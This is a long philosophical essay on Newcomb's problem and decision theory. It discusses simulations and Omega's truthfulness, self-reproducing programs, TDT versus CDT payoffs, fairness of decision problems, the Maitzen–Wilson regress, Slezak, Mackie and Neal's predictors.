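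Another reply dismissed the complaint as verbal nitpicking, because Newcomb's problem doesn't require Omega to simulate anyone and estimating what happens in a hypothetical situation is not lying. Another commenter suggested starting with a predictor that is publicly known to make mistakes, so that nobody hears anything false about its accuracy, and letting its accuracy approach 100%. If the problem approaches the original one, the supposed lies make no difference to it. That may well be true of Newcomb's problem, but the doubtful statement in Problem 1 is about whether a simulation took place, and improving Omega's accuracy doesn't affect that.

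The same question came up in the comments on *My fundamental question about Omega*. In this post, Omega, which never errs or lies, tells someone it has predicted they will give it $5. The post concludes that they will, because Omega would not have made the prediction otherwise. A commenter asked how Omega finds such people. If it tries the announcement on detailed simulations and some of the simulated people refuse to pay, has it lied to them?

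One participant thought Omega could consider scenarios in which it would be wrong, and rule them out, without lying, just as people can imagine themselves lying without having lied. Someone else compared this to predicting that a hand would slightly cool a pot of boiling water, which can be done without putting one in. The opposing view was that simulating a conscious person is an act, especially from that person's point of view, and that the simulated person plainly hears something false.

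The participant who held this view saw two ways to keep Omega honest. Either the simulated Omega lies and the real one doesn't, or lying to a simulated mind doesn't count as lying. The participant expected the second option to be extremely unpopular on LessWrong, and also suggested replacing "Omega never lies" with the safer promise that Omega will not lie to "you" during the experiment. This helps little in Problem 1, because the simulated TDT agent also hears the promise, and Omega would break it by giving that agent the original announcement.

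The disagreement is partly about whether simulations are conscious, and some commenters on Problem 1 assumed that the simulations in it were not. But Problem 1 doesn't require settling this, because the either-or message and the third-person description are true whoever hears them. With either wording, Omega can be truthful to everyone while running only one simulation.

### A program that contains its own text

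The third-person description refers to itself, since both players hear "this description". That could look like another regress: to describe the game fully, the description would have to include what the players hear, which is the description, which includes what the players hear, and so on. A program can avoid this. It can build a complete copy of its own text and hand that to each player:

```
t = 't = %r\ntext = t %% t\nbox_b = 1000000 if tdt(text) == 1 else 0\npayoff = box_b + (1000 if chooser(text) == 2 else 0)'
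text = t % t
box_b = 1000000 if tdt(text) == 1 else 0
payoff = box_b + (1000 if chooser(text) == 2 else 0)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` becomes a single percent sign, so the result is exactly the four lines above. The third line is the simulation, which runs TDT on this text and fills box B. The fourth line gives the same text to the person in the room and pays out. As before, 1 means only box B and 2 means both.

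Programs that produce their own text are called quines. An English instruction can also reproduce itself: Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it prints the instruction itself. The instruction quotes only its first half and gives directions for reconstructing the rest, so it doesn't have to contain a copy of itself inside a copy of itself.

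Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that whatever a program could do with its own text as an extra input, some program can do without being given that text. For any computable procedure f that takes the text of a program and a further input y, there is a program e that, on every input y, gives the same result as f given e's own text and y. A commenter on *My fundamental question about Omega* used this idea when the post's author worried that Omega's prediction referred to itself, replying that quines exist, so self-reference alone is no objection.

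Every statement the text makes about the game is true in both calls. The program calls `tdt` once and `chooser` once, both with the same text, as the text describes, and the text doesn't mention an earlier run of the program. If the chooser is TDT, it cannot tell from the text which of the two calls it is in. It takes only B, and the payoff is $1,000,000. If the chooser is a program that always returns 2, the payoff is $1,001,000.

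Two calls are enough as long as TDT doesn't decide by running the text. If it tried to find its payoff by running all four lines with itself as the chooser, the third line would call `tdt(text)`, which would run the four lines again, and no call would ever return. This is the same regress as in the endless program for Problem 1, except that the chooser causes it instead of Omega. But an agent that follows another theory can run `tdt(text)` itself, learn that TDT takes only B, and then take both boxes, for three calls in all.

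TDT can examine the text in other ways. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a LessWrong post on deterministic agents, presents Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent twice. The agent can read the program's source code and its own, and it searches for proofs about its payoff, up to a fixed length. A commenter pointed out that a simpler method works when the calls to the agent are easy to find. For each possible answer, the agent replaces the calls with that answer and runs the program. It then picks the answer with the highest payoff.

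In the four-line program, with TDT as the chooser, replacing both calls with 1 gives $1,000,000 and replacing both with 2 gives $1,000. Neither test run calls TDT, so the deliberation stops. The simpler method fails if the world contains a disguised copy that the agent doesn't recognise, though the agent may be able to prove that the copy gives the same answer it does.

Containing a complete description is much easier than running a complete simulation. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, uses Kleene's theorem to show that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer. The simulated universe contains a computer running the same simulation, and so on without end. Wolpert's result holds for any universe whose dynamics a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute,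 and in which someone could build any such machine. Wolpert does not claim that the actual universe meets these conditions.

Problem 1 requires an infinite series of simulations, all finished before the outer choice. A universe that simulates itself in this way does not meet that requirement if its computer needs more than a minute to simulate a minute. Each inner simulation then lags behind the one that contains it, so only finitely many have started at any given time.

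### Sneaky strategies and the coin-flip variant

So far, TDT's $1,000 shortfall disappears only when the simulated agent hears something different than the real agent does. In May 2012, drnickbone explored whether a cleverer TDT agent could find such a difference for itself in a follow-up post, *Sneaky strategies for TDT*. In the main strategy, the agent uses all its evidence to try to find out whether it is the simulated agent. It takes both boxes if it can prove that it isn't, and otherwise takes only B.

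This would work if Omega revealed the full source code of the simulated agent, including its memories and beliefs on entering the room. The real agent could obtain its own code, by quining if necessary, and compare the two. Any difference, even a comment that didn't affect how the program ran, would prove that the agent was not the simulation.

One worry was that such agents would stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. TDT agents cooperate when they regard their decisions as linked. If they treated every small difference between them as a reason to regard their decisions as separate, they might cooperate only with exact clones.

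A commenter on the original post answered with the example of two TDT agents, Alice and Bob, whose code differs only in a comment giving the agent's name. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faces an agent that is identical except for the name, so their situations match and both cooperate. In Problem 1, if Omega simulates Alice, their situations differ. Alice takes only B because she faces a simulation of herself, while Bob takes both because he faces a simulation of someone else, which will take only B whatever he does. Another commenter objected that Alice and Bob are either functionally identical or not, but eventually agreed that two identical procedures can act differently when they face different problems.

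A more serious limit of the strategy is that Omega doesn't have to reveal any code. It could say that it picked the simulated agent at random from many kinds of TDT agent. No TDT agent could then prove that it wasn't the simulated agent, so all of them would take only B. Omega could also draw from a population in which only some agents follow TDT, and then its announcement wouldn't need to mention TDT.

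The simplest example is the coin-flip variant, in which Omega simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. Omega can again keep this finite and truthful by adding that the listener may be the simulated agent. If CDT agents take both boxes, box B is empty on heads and full on tails, but a CDT agent who suspects that it is the simulation might not take both.

TDT agents therefore average $500,000, and CDT agents average $501,000 because they also collect $1,000 whether box B is full or empty. TDT agents leave the $1,000 behind, so the $500,500 average given for them in a comment under *Sneaky strategies for TDT* is too high. They could average that much only by taking the $1,000 when box B is empty.

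If the simulated agent takes only B with probability q, box B is full with probability q, regardless of who is choosing. Someone who takes only B then averages q × $1,000,000, and someone who takes both averages $1,000 more, whatever the mixture of agents. TDT's shortfall therefore arises whenever Omega fills the box according to the choice of an agent drawn from a population in which some take only B and others take both. It doesn't depend on the regress or on the word "TDT" in the announcement.

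Taking both boxes would not help TDT. If followers of each theory are equally likely to be in the simulation, their average payoffs are as follows:

| | Followers of the other theory take only B | Followers of the other theory take both |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of this theory take only B | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Followers of this theory take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the followers of a theory earn $499,000 more if they all take only B. This includes CDT agents, even though they already earn $1,000 more than TDT agents in this game. A commenter said that CDT agents make a mistake that happens to cost them less than it costs TDT agents.

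TDT's recommendation depends on how common TDT agents are. If the simulated agent follows TDT with probability p, taking only B gains p × $1,000,000 and loses $1,000, so a TDT agent takes only B when p is above 0.001. Below that, TDT agents take both boxes like everyone else, and the gap disappears.

drnickbone also considered a TDT agent that refuses to let any rival beat it. It would take both boxes in Problem 1, so that it and the CDT agent would each get $1,000. The idea is that a theory that never falls behind would eventually dominate the population of agents. But in a single game the agent would give up $999,000 to eliminate a difference of $1,000, and drnickbone remarked that it sounded like a rather unfriendly kind of AI.

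### Are these problems fair?

Fairness matters here because defenders of TDT and its successors criticise CDT for earning less in Newcomb's problem. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, they hold that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good it is for the agent. Critics can therefore ask why earning less in Problem 1 doesn't count against TDT.

Some problems are obviously unfair and prove nothing about which decision theory is better. In drnickbone's example, Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the person in the room is running TDT. Another commenter imagined Alphabetic Decision Theory, which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Omega could make this theory win by paying its followers and torturing everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's test for fairness excludes such cases by requiring that the outcome depend only on what agents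 do and what others predict they will do, not on what kind of agent they are.

Problem 1 seems to pass this test, because Omega puts the same money in the boxes for everyone without checking who is in the room. One commenter accepted this but thought that the problem still acts like an unfair one, and that the definition had missed something. Another commenter illustrated the gap with TDT-prime, an agent that differs from TDT in some irrelevant way. It reasons just as TDT does, yet takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000. Another complaint was that a TDT agent may have to decide twice, once in the simulation and once in the room, while everyone else decides only once.

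Defenders of CDT and TDT disagree about what a TDT agent would have received if it had taken both boxes. A defender of CDT will say $1,001,000, because box B was already full. On that view, every agent had the same two options, TDT chose the worse one, and the problem is fair. A defender of TDT will say $1,000, because the simulated agent would also have taken both boxes. On that view, the other agents had an option that TDT lacked.

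Newcomb's problem produces the same disagreement with the sides reversed. A defender of CDT can say that an agent who takes both boxes was never offered the million, since Omega had already left it out, and that Omega is rewarding irrationality. A defender of TDT will reply that anyone could have had the million by taking one box. Each side must therefore rely on its own view of what depends on a choice to call one problem fair and the other unfair. Someone neutral could reasonably accept both problems as tests or reject both.

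The coin-flip variant is harder for defenders of TDT to dismiss, because it treats the two theories symmetrically. One commenter concluded that the useful question is whether the best an agent can do in a problem is also the best that anyone can do, rather than whether the problem is fair. In the coin-flip variant, TDT does as well as it can given what CDT agents do, but still doesn't come first.

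There may be no decision theory that always does best. In drnickbone's Problem 2, Omega offers ten boxes and lets the chooser take one. It has put $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. A TDT agent that might be an exact copy of the simulated one can do no better than pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of winning. Everyone else can work this out and win by taking box 1. A commenter observed that Omega could do the same to any decision theory by simulating that theory instead, and compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Another argued that such problems are useless for ranking theories but don't show that there is no best one.

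One commenter proposed classifying as unfair every problem that simulates a particular decision theory, but recognized that a computation can be equivalent to simulating TDT without mentioning TDT. The rule would also exclude the coin-flip variant, which treats both theories the same. Others preferred to ask which problems agents are likely to meet in practice.

One-boxers can also end up poorer in a problem that doesn't simulate any named theory. In Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* (2012), infinitely many copies of the chooser stand in a line, and each cares only about its own money. Each first receives $1,000 if the copy before it took both boxes in a Newcomb problem, and $100 if that copy took one. Each then faces a Newcomb problem with $10 in one box and $100 or nothing in the other. Copies that take one box end up with $200 or $100, and copies that take both end up with $1,010 or $1,110.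 Schwarz thought this came close to a case that the philosopher David Lewis had conjectured to be impossible.

An EDT agent incurs the loss because it takes one box. The first payment has already arrived by the time it chooses, so its choice is no longer evidence about that payment. A UDT agent avoids the loss by taking both boxes, since with a perfect predictor, a policy of always taking both gives every copy $1,010, while always taking one gives every copy $200.

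## The claim that Newcomb's problem itself contains a regress

The regress in Problem 1 starts with something Omega says, so Omega can avoid it by saying something else. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, claim to have found a second regress, which rewording can't remove because it arises even if the predictor never speaks. They conclude that nobody understands Newcomb's problem or can solve it.

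### Three descriptions of the choice

Maitzen and Wilson assume that the rational choice depends on what the chooser believes. If the box with the $1,000 would explode when touched, it would still be rational for someone with no reason to suspect this to take it, even though leaving it alone would be better. A description of Newcomb's problem therefore has to include the chooser's beliefs, and Maitzen and Wilson try three descriptions.

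In C1, the chooser sees the two boxes but has no belief about whether the contents of the closed one depend on a prediction. The chooser should obviously take both, because they have no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Even if taking both is the right answer to Newcomb's problem, it isn't obviously right there, so C1 must be a different problem.

In C2, which looks like Newcomb's problem, the chooser believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes the chooser will take. Maitzen and Wilson ask in which circumstances the chooser will take them. These circumstances can't be those of C1, so they must be ones in which the chooser believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes the chooser will take. But this answer ends with the same phrase as C2, so the same question arises about it and about every later answer.

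In C3, the chooser believes that the predictor has predicted two boxes. The closed box is then empty, and the chooser should obviously take both. Maitzen and Wilson hold that C2 is the same as C3 unless one expands the phrase "how many boxes you will take" in the way just described. This is puzzling, because believing that someone has made a prediction is different from believing that they have made a particular one. Perhaps they think that, without the expansion, the prediction would be about a chooser in C1, who obviously takes both boxes. The chooser in C2 could then infer that the predictor expected two.

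On their view, the description fails whether or not it stops. If it stops, taking both boxes is trivially correct and the problem is of no interest. If it doesn't, it is infinitely long, and no human being can understand it.

Maitzen and Wilson's argument depends only on what the prediction is about. It applies whether the predictor is right 51% of the time or always, whether it scans brains or asks people their age, and however much money is in the boxes.

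This also separates their regress from the one in Problem 1, where the difficulty was whether anyone could run all the simulations. Here, each level is a clause in a description, and the difficulty is whether anyone could understand that description. A predictor that simulates nobody avoids the first regress but not the second. Conversely, an endless series of simulations can have a short description, such as "one at noon on every earlier day".

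### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Player A's payoff depends on whether player B cooperates. They say a player who wants the highest payoff cooperates only if she believes her opponent will. They infer that A's payoff depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on without end. They think both this regress and the single-round game are incomprehensible.

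The inference fails. Maitzen and Wilson cite the philosopher Philip Pettit for the view that cooperating in a single round is irrational, and they point out that their premise is still true if no rational player ever cooperates. But if B defects whatever she believes, A's payoff doesn't depend on B's beliefs, so the endless statement is false.

They exempt the repeated game, because a player there can have a reason to cooperate without expecting cooperation. A player using Tit-for-Tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In their view, repeating Newcomb's problem doesn't remove the regress, because a single round already contains it.

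Writers on the Prisoner's Dilemma often assume common knowledge, meaning that both players know the rules, both know that both know them, and so on. In a footnote, Maitzen and Wilson grant that this is a regress too, but are unsure whether it makes the game incomprehensible. It doesn't seem to, because two players who read the rules aloud to each other can play without working out any of the layers, though they could work out as many as they like. Someone who accepts this needs a reason to treat the layers in C2 differently.

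### Three objections and their replies

Maitzen and Wilson answer at greatest length the objection that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a prediction. According to this objection, the chooser only has to accept that the million is probably there if they take one box and probably absent if they take both, while also believing that their choice has no influence on whether it is there. Maitzen and Wilson first reply that such a strange combination of beliefs needs a motivation, which the story of the predictor is supposed to supply.

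Their second reply is that the regress returns. The usual definition of the probability of X given Y is the probability of both divided by the probability of Y, so it has no value if Y has probability zero. A rational chooser who didn't accept the conditional probabilities would be certain to take both boxes, so taking one would have probability zero. The probabilities conditional on taking one box would then have no values for the chooser to accept, so the chooser can accept them only if the chooser already accepts them.

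This is a circle, but a harmless one. Suppose that the chooser is undecided, giving each choice a probability of 50%, and thinks the predictor is 99% reliable. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes one box | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Chooser takes both | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Every conditional probability has a value, and the chooser can hold all four beliefs at once without accepting any of them first. The predictor's past record could be the evidence for them. Maitzen and Wilson might say that a rational chooser wouldn't be undecided, but the chooser is deliberating to find out which choice is rational. A chooser who gives one-boxing a probability of zero beforehand has already assumed that it is the wrong answer.

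Their reply also covers a case without a predictor, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The philosopher Terence Horgan thinks that giving up smoking for that reason could be rational only if the story were changed so that the agent believes the gene makes smokers tend to continue "when confronted with the present decision problem". Maitzen and Wilson ask which problem that is, and the regress begins again.

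An anonymous referee raised a different objection, that all of game theory is circular in this way. A player is rational if she maximises her expected payoff on the assumption that her opponent is rational, and the opponent's rationality is defined the same way. Maitzen and Wilson reply that nobody could learn what "rational" means from such a definition. They are right about the definition, but game theorists don't need it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, which anyone can check from the payoffs. The strategies depend on each other, but nobody has to understand one before the other.

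The third objection is that people understand the idea of a God who foreknows their actions, even though the idea leads to a similar regress. Maitzen and Wilson aren't convinced of this, and cite philosophers who doubt that omniscience is coherent. They say an infinite intellect might grasp the idea, but it is unclear whether a finite one can.

A more ordinary example would be harder to dismiss. Suppose a waiter tells a regular customer that the kitchen has already started on the dish he expects her to order, and that he took into account that she would hear this. She now believes that he has predicted what she will order given that she holds this very belief. The belief may affect her order, since one dish will arrive sooner than the others. If Maitzen and Wilson are right, she can't understand what the waiter said.

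### Describing the choice in finitely many words

Someone asked which circumstances the prediction is about might answer "these". Maitzen and Wilson anticipate this answer and reject it, asking what "these" circumstances are. But people can refer to a situation without describing it. Suppose the predictor has predicted what a certain person will do in a certain room at noon on Tuesday. The person's beliefs at that time are part of the situation, as is the colour of the walls, but we can pick out the situation by its date and place without mentioning the beliefs or the colour.

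They could reply that the chooser's belief isn't a detail like the colour of the walls. It is what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from C1, so a description has to include it. That is true, but it takes only a few more words. An instruction sheet could read:

> Before you read this sheet, someone who knew what it says predicted how many boxes you would take after reading it. If the prediction was one, the closed box contains $1,000,000. If it was two, the closed box is empty. The open box contains $1,000.

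The answer to "take in which circumstances?" is now "after reading this sheet". The words "this sheet" refer to a piece of paper, which a reader can find without replacing the words with a copy of the text. This answers an objection Maitzen and Wilson might make, that "this sheet" is short for everything on the sheet, which includes the words "this sheet", and so on. If someone wanted the description to include the full text, a program that builds its own text, like the one for Problem 1, could supply it.

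The equation x = 0.3 + x/10 can be expanded endlessly but still has a finite solution. Replacing x on the right with the whole right-hand side gives 0.3 + 0.03 + x/100, and the replacement can be repeated forever. x is still comprehensible, because subtracting x/10 from both sides shows that it is 1/3. Similarly, C2 describes a situation partly by reference to that same situation, and expanding the reference is optional.

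The comparison isn't exact, because the equation has one solution while C2 fits many situations, including some where the chooser takes one box and some where they take both. But a decision problem is supposed to leave the choice open.

Maitzen and Wilson say that objections that merely repeat a version of C2, or express disbelief, don't merit further response. They compare Newcomb's problem to the Liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false". On one standard view, each word in it makes sense but the sentence as a whole is meaningless. But self-reference alone doesn't make a sentence meaningless, because "This sentence has five words" is meaningful and true. The Liar is troublesome because nothing besides the sentence itself settles whether it is true. In Newcomb's problem, whether someone made a prediction and filled the box is settled by events that took place before the chooser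 believed anything about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a distinction that helps explain the disagreement. Suppose someone explains "A is F" as "A is bound to F-ness". That is a statement of the same kind, so it can be explained in the same way, and so on without end. This regress is a defect if the listener didn't already understand such statements, because every step requires that understanding. It is arguably harmless if the listener understood them and only wanted to know what makes them true. Readers of Newcomb's problem already know what it is to take a box and to predict that someone will. The regress would matter only if they had to get that understanding from the expanded description.

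### Slezak and the comparison with the Liar

Peter Slezak also thinks that Newcomb's problem has no right answer, but rejects the claim that nobody can understand it. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), he treats Maitzen and Wilson's regress as a symptom of an intelligible circularity. He draws the opposite lesson from the Liar, which is a paradox because the sentence does mean something and appears to be both true and false.

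Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*, traces such paradoxes to self-reference combined with negation. "This sentence is true" produces no contradiction because it contains no negation. Self-reference can also run through a second sentence. If one sentence says that the next is true, and the next says that the first is false, neither can consistently be true or false. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes the place of the second sentence. The chooser tries to outguess the predictor, whose prediction depends on the chooser's own reasoning.

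Slezak describes a simpler game with two boxes, X and Y, in which the predictor puts a million dollars in whichever box it expects the chooser not to take. A chooser who leans towards X realises that the predictor will have foreseen this and put the money in Y. But if the chooser switches to Y, the predictor will have foreseen that too and put the money in X, and so on. The 2005 paper states the same idea as two premises: the chooser chooses the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever the chooser chooses. Together, these imply that the chooser chooses the opposite of what the chooser chooses.

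The two lines do contradict each other, but the first isn't a rule of either game. In the game with X and Y, the chooser wants to do the opposite of what the predictor expects, but can't if the predictor is perfect. The predictor can simulate a deterministic chooser once, see that it takes X, and put the money in Y. The chooser gets nothing, but the game is coherent and requires only one simulation.

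Newcomb's problem gives the chooser even less reason to try to defy the prediction, because someone who takes one box gets the million when the predictor is right. Slezak regards taking both boxes as a futile attempt to outsmart the predictor and thereby oneself. That fits someone hoping for $1,001,000, but not the two-boxers Nozick described, who expect to leave with $1,000 and have no reason to keep changing their minds.

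Slezak's own proposed experiment also counts against the charge of incoherence. Electrical activity in the brain begins roughly 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to act. Electrodes on the scalp could detect it, and a computer could then fill the closed box or leave it empty just before the conscious choice. Slezak says that this would present the subject with exactly the same problem. If so, the problem can't be logically impossible, contrary to his 1998 claim. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, nevertheless maintains that such a simulation would establish his analysis. Neal objects to the experiment for a different reason, which is that less than half a second between the prediction and the choice leaves no time to deliberate.

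Others have doubted that there is a right choice. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (Slezak, 2006) counts the philosophers Roy Sorensen and Graham Priest among them. It also reports that the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey came to compare Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, which climbs continuously yet ends where it began. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) tries to re-establish the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Priest.

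### Can anyone stage Newcomb's problem?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie rejected the problem for a different reason. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), he considered a "seer" who has correctly predicted every player's choice so far, and asked what could explain this record. If the seer cheats or the choice affects the past, taking one box makes sense, but these explanations depart from the problem as people naturally understand it. If the seer's successes were a coincidence, taking both boxes makes sense, but then the seer has no real power to predict. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what the player should do if the player's character rigidly determines the choice. He concluded that no conceivable situation meets all the conditions the problem is intended to have.

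Mackie therefore denies that the parts of the story fit together, not that people understand them. An October 2025 blog post by thiagovscoelho takes his side and argues that anyone who believes they are facing Newcomb's problem is mistaken. They would have to know that their choice will probably match the prediction before knowing what they will choose. According to the post, any link between choice and prediction close enough to justify that belief either leaves nothing to decide or could be broken by deliberation.

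The regress argument leaves out the predictor's track record. If earlier participants also deliberated freely and the predictor was usually right about them, its record already reflects the effects of deliberation. A later participant can therefore expect the prediction to match their choice without knowing either.

Neal offers his statistical predictors as an answer to Mackie and to José Luis Bermúdez, who had challenged philosophers to produce a fully described case. Such a predictor sorts people into groups. In one of his examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor expects the majority choice in each group, it predicts correctly for 73.3% of those who take one box and 89.4% of those who take both. It can make both figures 77.0% by also predicting one box for a random 13.9% of the larger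 group.

The predictor first has to find out how people in each group choose. Answers to a hypothetical question aren't reliable enough, so it has to observe people who believe they face a real Newcomb problem. But it can't yet predict well, so Neal has it invent a record of success, perhaps with bribed witnesses. If the accuracy it can achieve from the results differs from the accuracy it claimed, it starts again with new people and a lower claim. Once the two figures match, it can play the real game and tell later participants the truth.

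This procedure deals with the circularity that troubled Maitzen and Wilson. People's choices depend on what they believe about the predictor, and the predictor's accuracy depends on their choices, but the experimenter only has to find an accuracy that remains correct when people are told about it. Neal admits that there might be no such accuracy. People told that the predictor is 70% accurate might be only 65% predictable, people told 65% might be only 60% predictable, and so on down to chance. He thinks this unlikely, since people who trust the predictor less may choose differently without becoming harder to predict.

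The procedure also partly resembles the finite versions of Problem 1 in which Omega lies to the simulated agent. The first people to face the problem hear about a record that doesn't exist, so that later people can hear about a real one. A truthful predictor might avoid this by first claiming 50% accuracy, which it can achieve by tossing a coin, and raising the figure in small steps as results come in. This would work only if a slightly higher claim changed people's choices slightly.

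Neal's participants also must not know too much about the predictor's method, or EDT and CDT will no longer conflict. He criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is one and knows that nearly all of them take both boxes, she can work out that the closed box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

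Neal describes an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky that came fairly close to a Newcomb problem. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice. They also told them that 92% of those who took only the closed box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. There was no such program, and the stakes were around a dollar. Of the 40 people, 65% took only the closed box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices, but Neal warns that this figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people.

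Neal counts the small stakes and the false claim among the reasons this wasn't a genuine Newcomb problem. Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* says that people face Newcomb's problem even if they only believe that someone has predicted their choice. The result is awkward for Maitzen and Wilson on either standard. They can say that the participants only seemed to understand the instructions, but the participants knew the options and what each was likely to pay, and it is hard to see what else they failed to understand.

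Neal's predictor with two categories needs no simulations, and at 77% accuracy the decision theories disagree as they do in Nozick's problem. EDT recommends taking one box, because that yields $770,000 on average and taking both yields $231,000. CDT recommends taking both, and Neal thinks CDT is right here. But Nozick considered it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it were right only 60% of the time. Neal disagrees about what people would do, and the later literature often uses an accuracy of 90%. Neal's categories answer Mackie for predictors of moderate accuracy, but they don't show how anyone could build a predictor that has never been wrong. For near-perfect prediction, Neal turns to simulation.

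## Newcomb's problem when the chooser may be the simulation

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the chooser accurately. The simulated chooser seems to see the same two boxes, has the same memories as the real chooser, and thinks through the same arguments, so neither can tell whether they are the simulation. The real chooser's decision comes too late to affect what is in the closed box, but the simulated chooser's decision causes the predictor to fill it or leave it empty. A follower of causal decision theory who might be the simulation therefore has a causal reason to take only the closed box.

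Neal (2006) published this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, twenty years before his work on statistical predictors. He had written it up about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached it independently and posted it in November 2005 in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. A blogger calling himself Count Iblis did the same a month later.

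### One simulation is enough

Neal argues that such an accurate predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain in detail and simulate what it does next, because almost any memory or inclination might affect a difficult decision. Neal accepts functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. If functionalism is true, the simulation is a conscious being too.

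Aaronson reaches the same point by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. In his example, a chooser remembers a summer camp, a counsellor and a forbidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in their names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor must have the same memory to foresee this. Aaronson therefore calls predicting the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably could predict everything else about the person. The name is an analogy with complete problems in computer science, where solving one would solve every other problem in its class.

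*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post whose author hadn't seen the earlier versions, lists the events in order. Omega scans a person, A, and simulates A in front of two boxes. The simulated person, B, chooses, Omega fills A's box accordingly, and then A chooses. B's decision affects what is in A's box, and A's decision affects only what A takes, so no influence runs backwards in time.

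Omega needs only one simulation, B. As a commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* suggested, Omega can end the simulation once B has chosen, so it never has to fill B's box. In the LessWrong post, Omega falsely tells B that it has already made its prediction. Omega could tell the truth to both A and B, still with one simulation, by using the either-or announcement from Problem 1.

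Neal also answers Nozick's argument that a friend who could see inside both boxes would want the chooser to take both, whatever the friend saw. Neal replies that a simulated chooser may have no friend in the room, and that a friend who was there and understood the situation would recommend one box. The second claim holds only if the friend might be simulated too, because a friend who knew that the room was real would still recommend both boxes. However, the chooser can't be sure that such a friend exists.

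### The 1/1001 threshold

Let q be the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that they are the simulation. Suppose also that they want the real chooser to end up with as much money as possible. If they are simulated, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to the real closed box. If they are real, it costs them $1,000. Under CDT, the expected advantage of taking one box is therefore

1,000,000q − 1,000(1 − q)

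dollars, which is positive whenever q is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. With one real chooser and one simulated chooser, q is naturally 1/2, and the advantage is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500.

In the 2026 paper, Neal sets out what the real chooser receives in each of the four possible situations:

| | Chooser is real, simulation took one | Chooser is real, simulation took both | Chooser is simulated, real one takes one | Chooser is simulated, real one takes both |
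|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in the first two columns, and taking one box is better by $1,000,000 in the last two. Neither act dominates the other, so the usual argument for taking both fails.

CDT's figure is $499,500 whatever the predictor's accuracy, R. EDT's is $999,000 × R, because an EDT agent also treats its choice as evidence about what the other chooser does. When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is about double CDT's because, as Neal explains, there are two choosers, and a decision by either to take one box is worth $499,500 to the real one. When R is 1/2, the choice is no evidence about the other chooser, so the two theories give the same figure.

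If the predictor simulates the chooser only some of the time, the right value of q is controversial. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that simulates the chooser when a coin lands tails and fills the box at random when it lands heads. One approach, halfing, keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and divides it equally between the real and simulated choosers, so q is 1/4. Another, thirding, gives equal weight to the real chooser on heads, the real chooser on tails and the simulated chooser on tails, so q is 1/3.

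Both values are far above 1/1001, but the difference between them matters when the prize is smaller. Suppose the closed box holds either $2,500 or nothing. Always taking one box raises the chance of the prize from 25% to 75%, which is worth $1,250 and costs $1,000, so it is the better policy. CDT also recommends one-boxing if q is 1/3, since it is then worth about $167 more on average than taking both boxes. If q is 1/4, one-boxing is worth $125 less on average, and CDT recommends taking both.

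### Does near-perfect prediction require a simulation?

If the predictor can predict the choice without a simulation, the chooser has no reason to think that they are in one. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that the predictor only has to foresee which boxes the chooser takes, and that this might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the chooser could base the decision on anything they liked. Another reader doubted this because people have limited computing power and can't draw on just any aspect of their experience.

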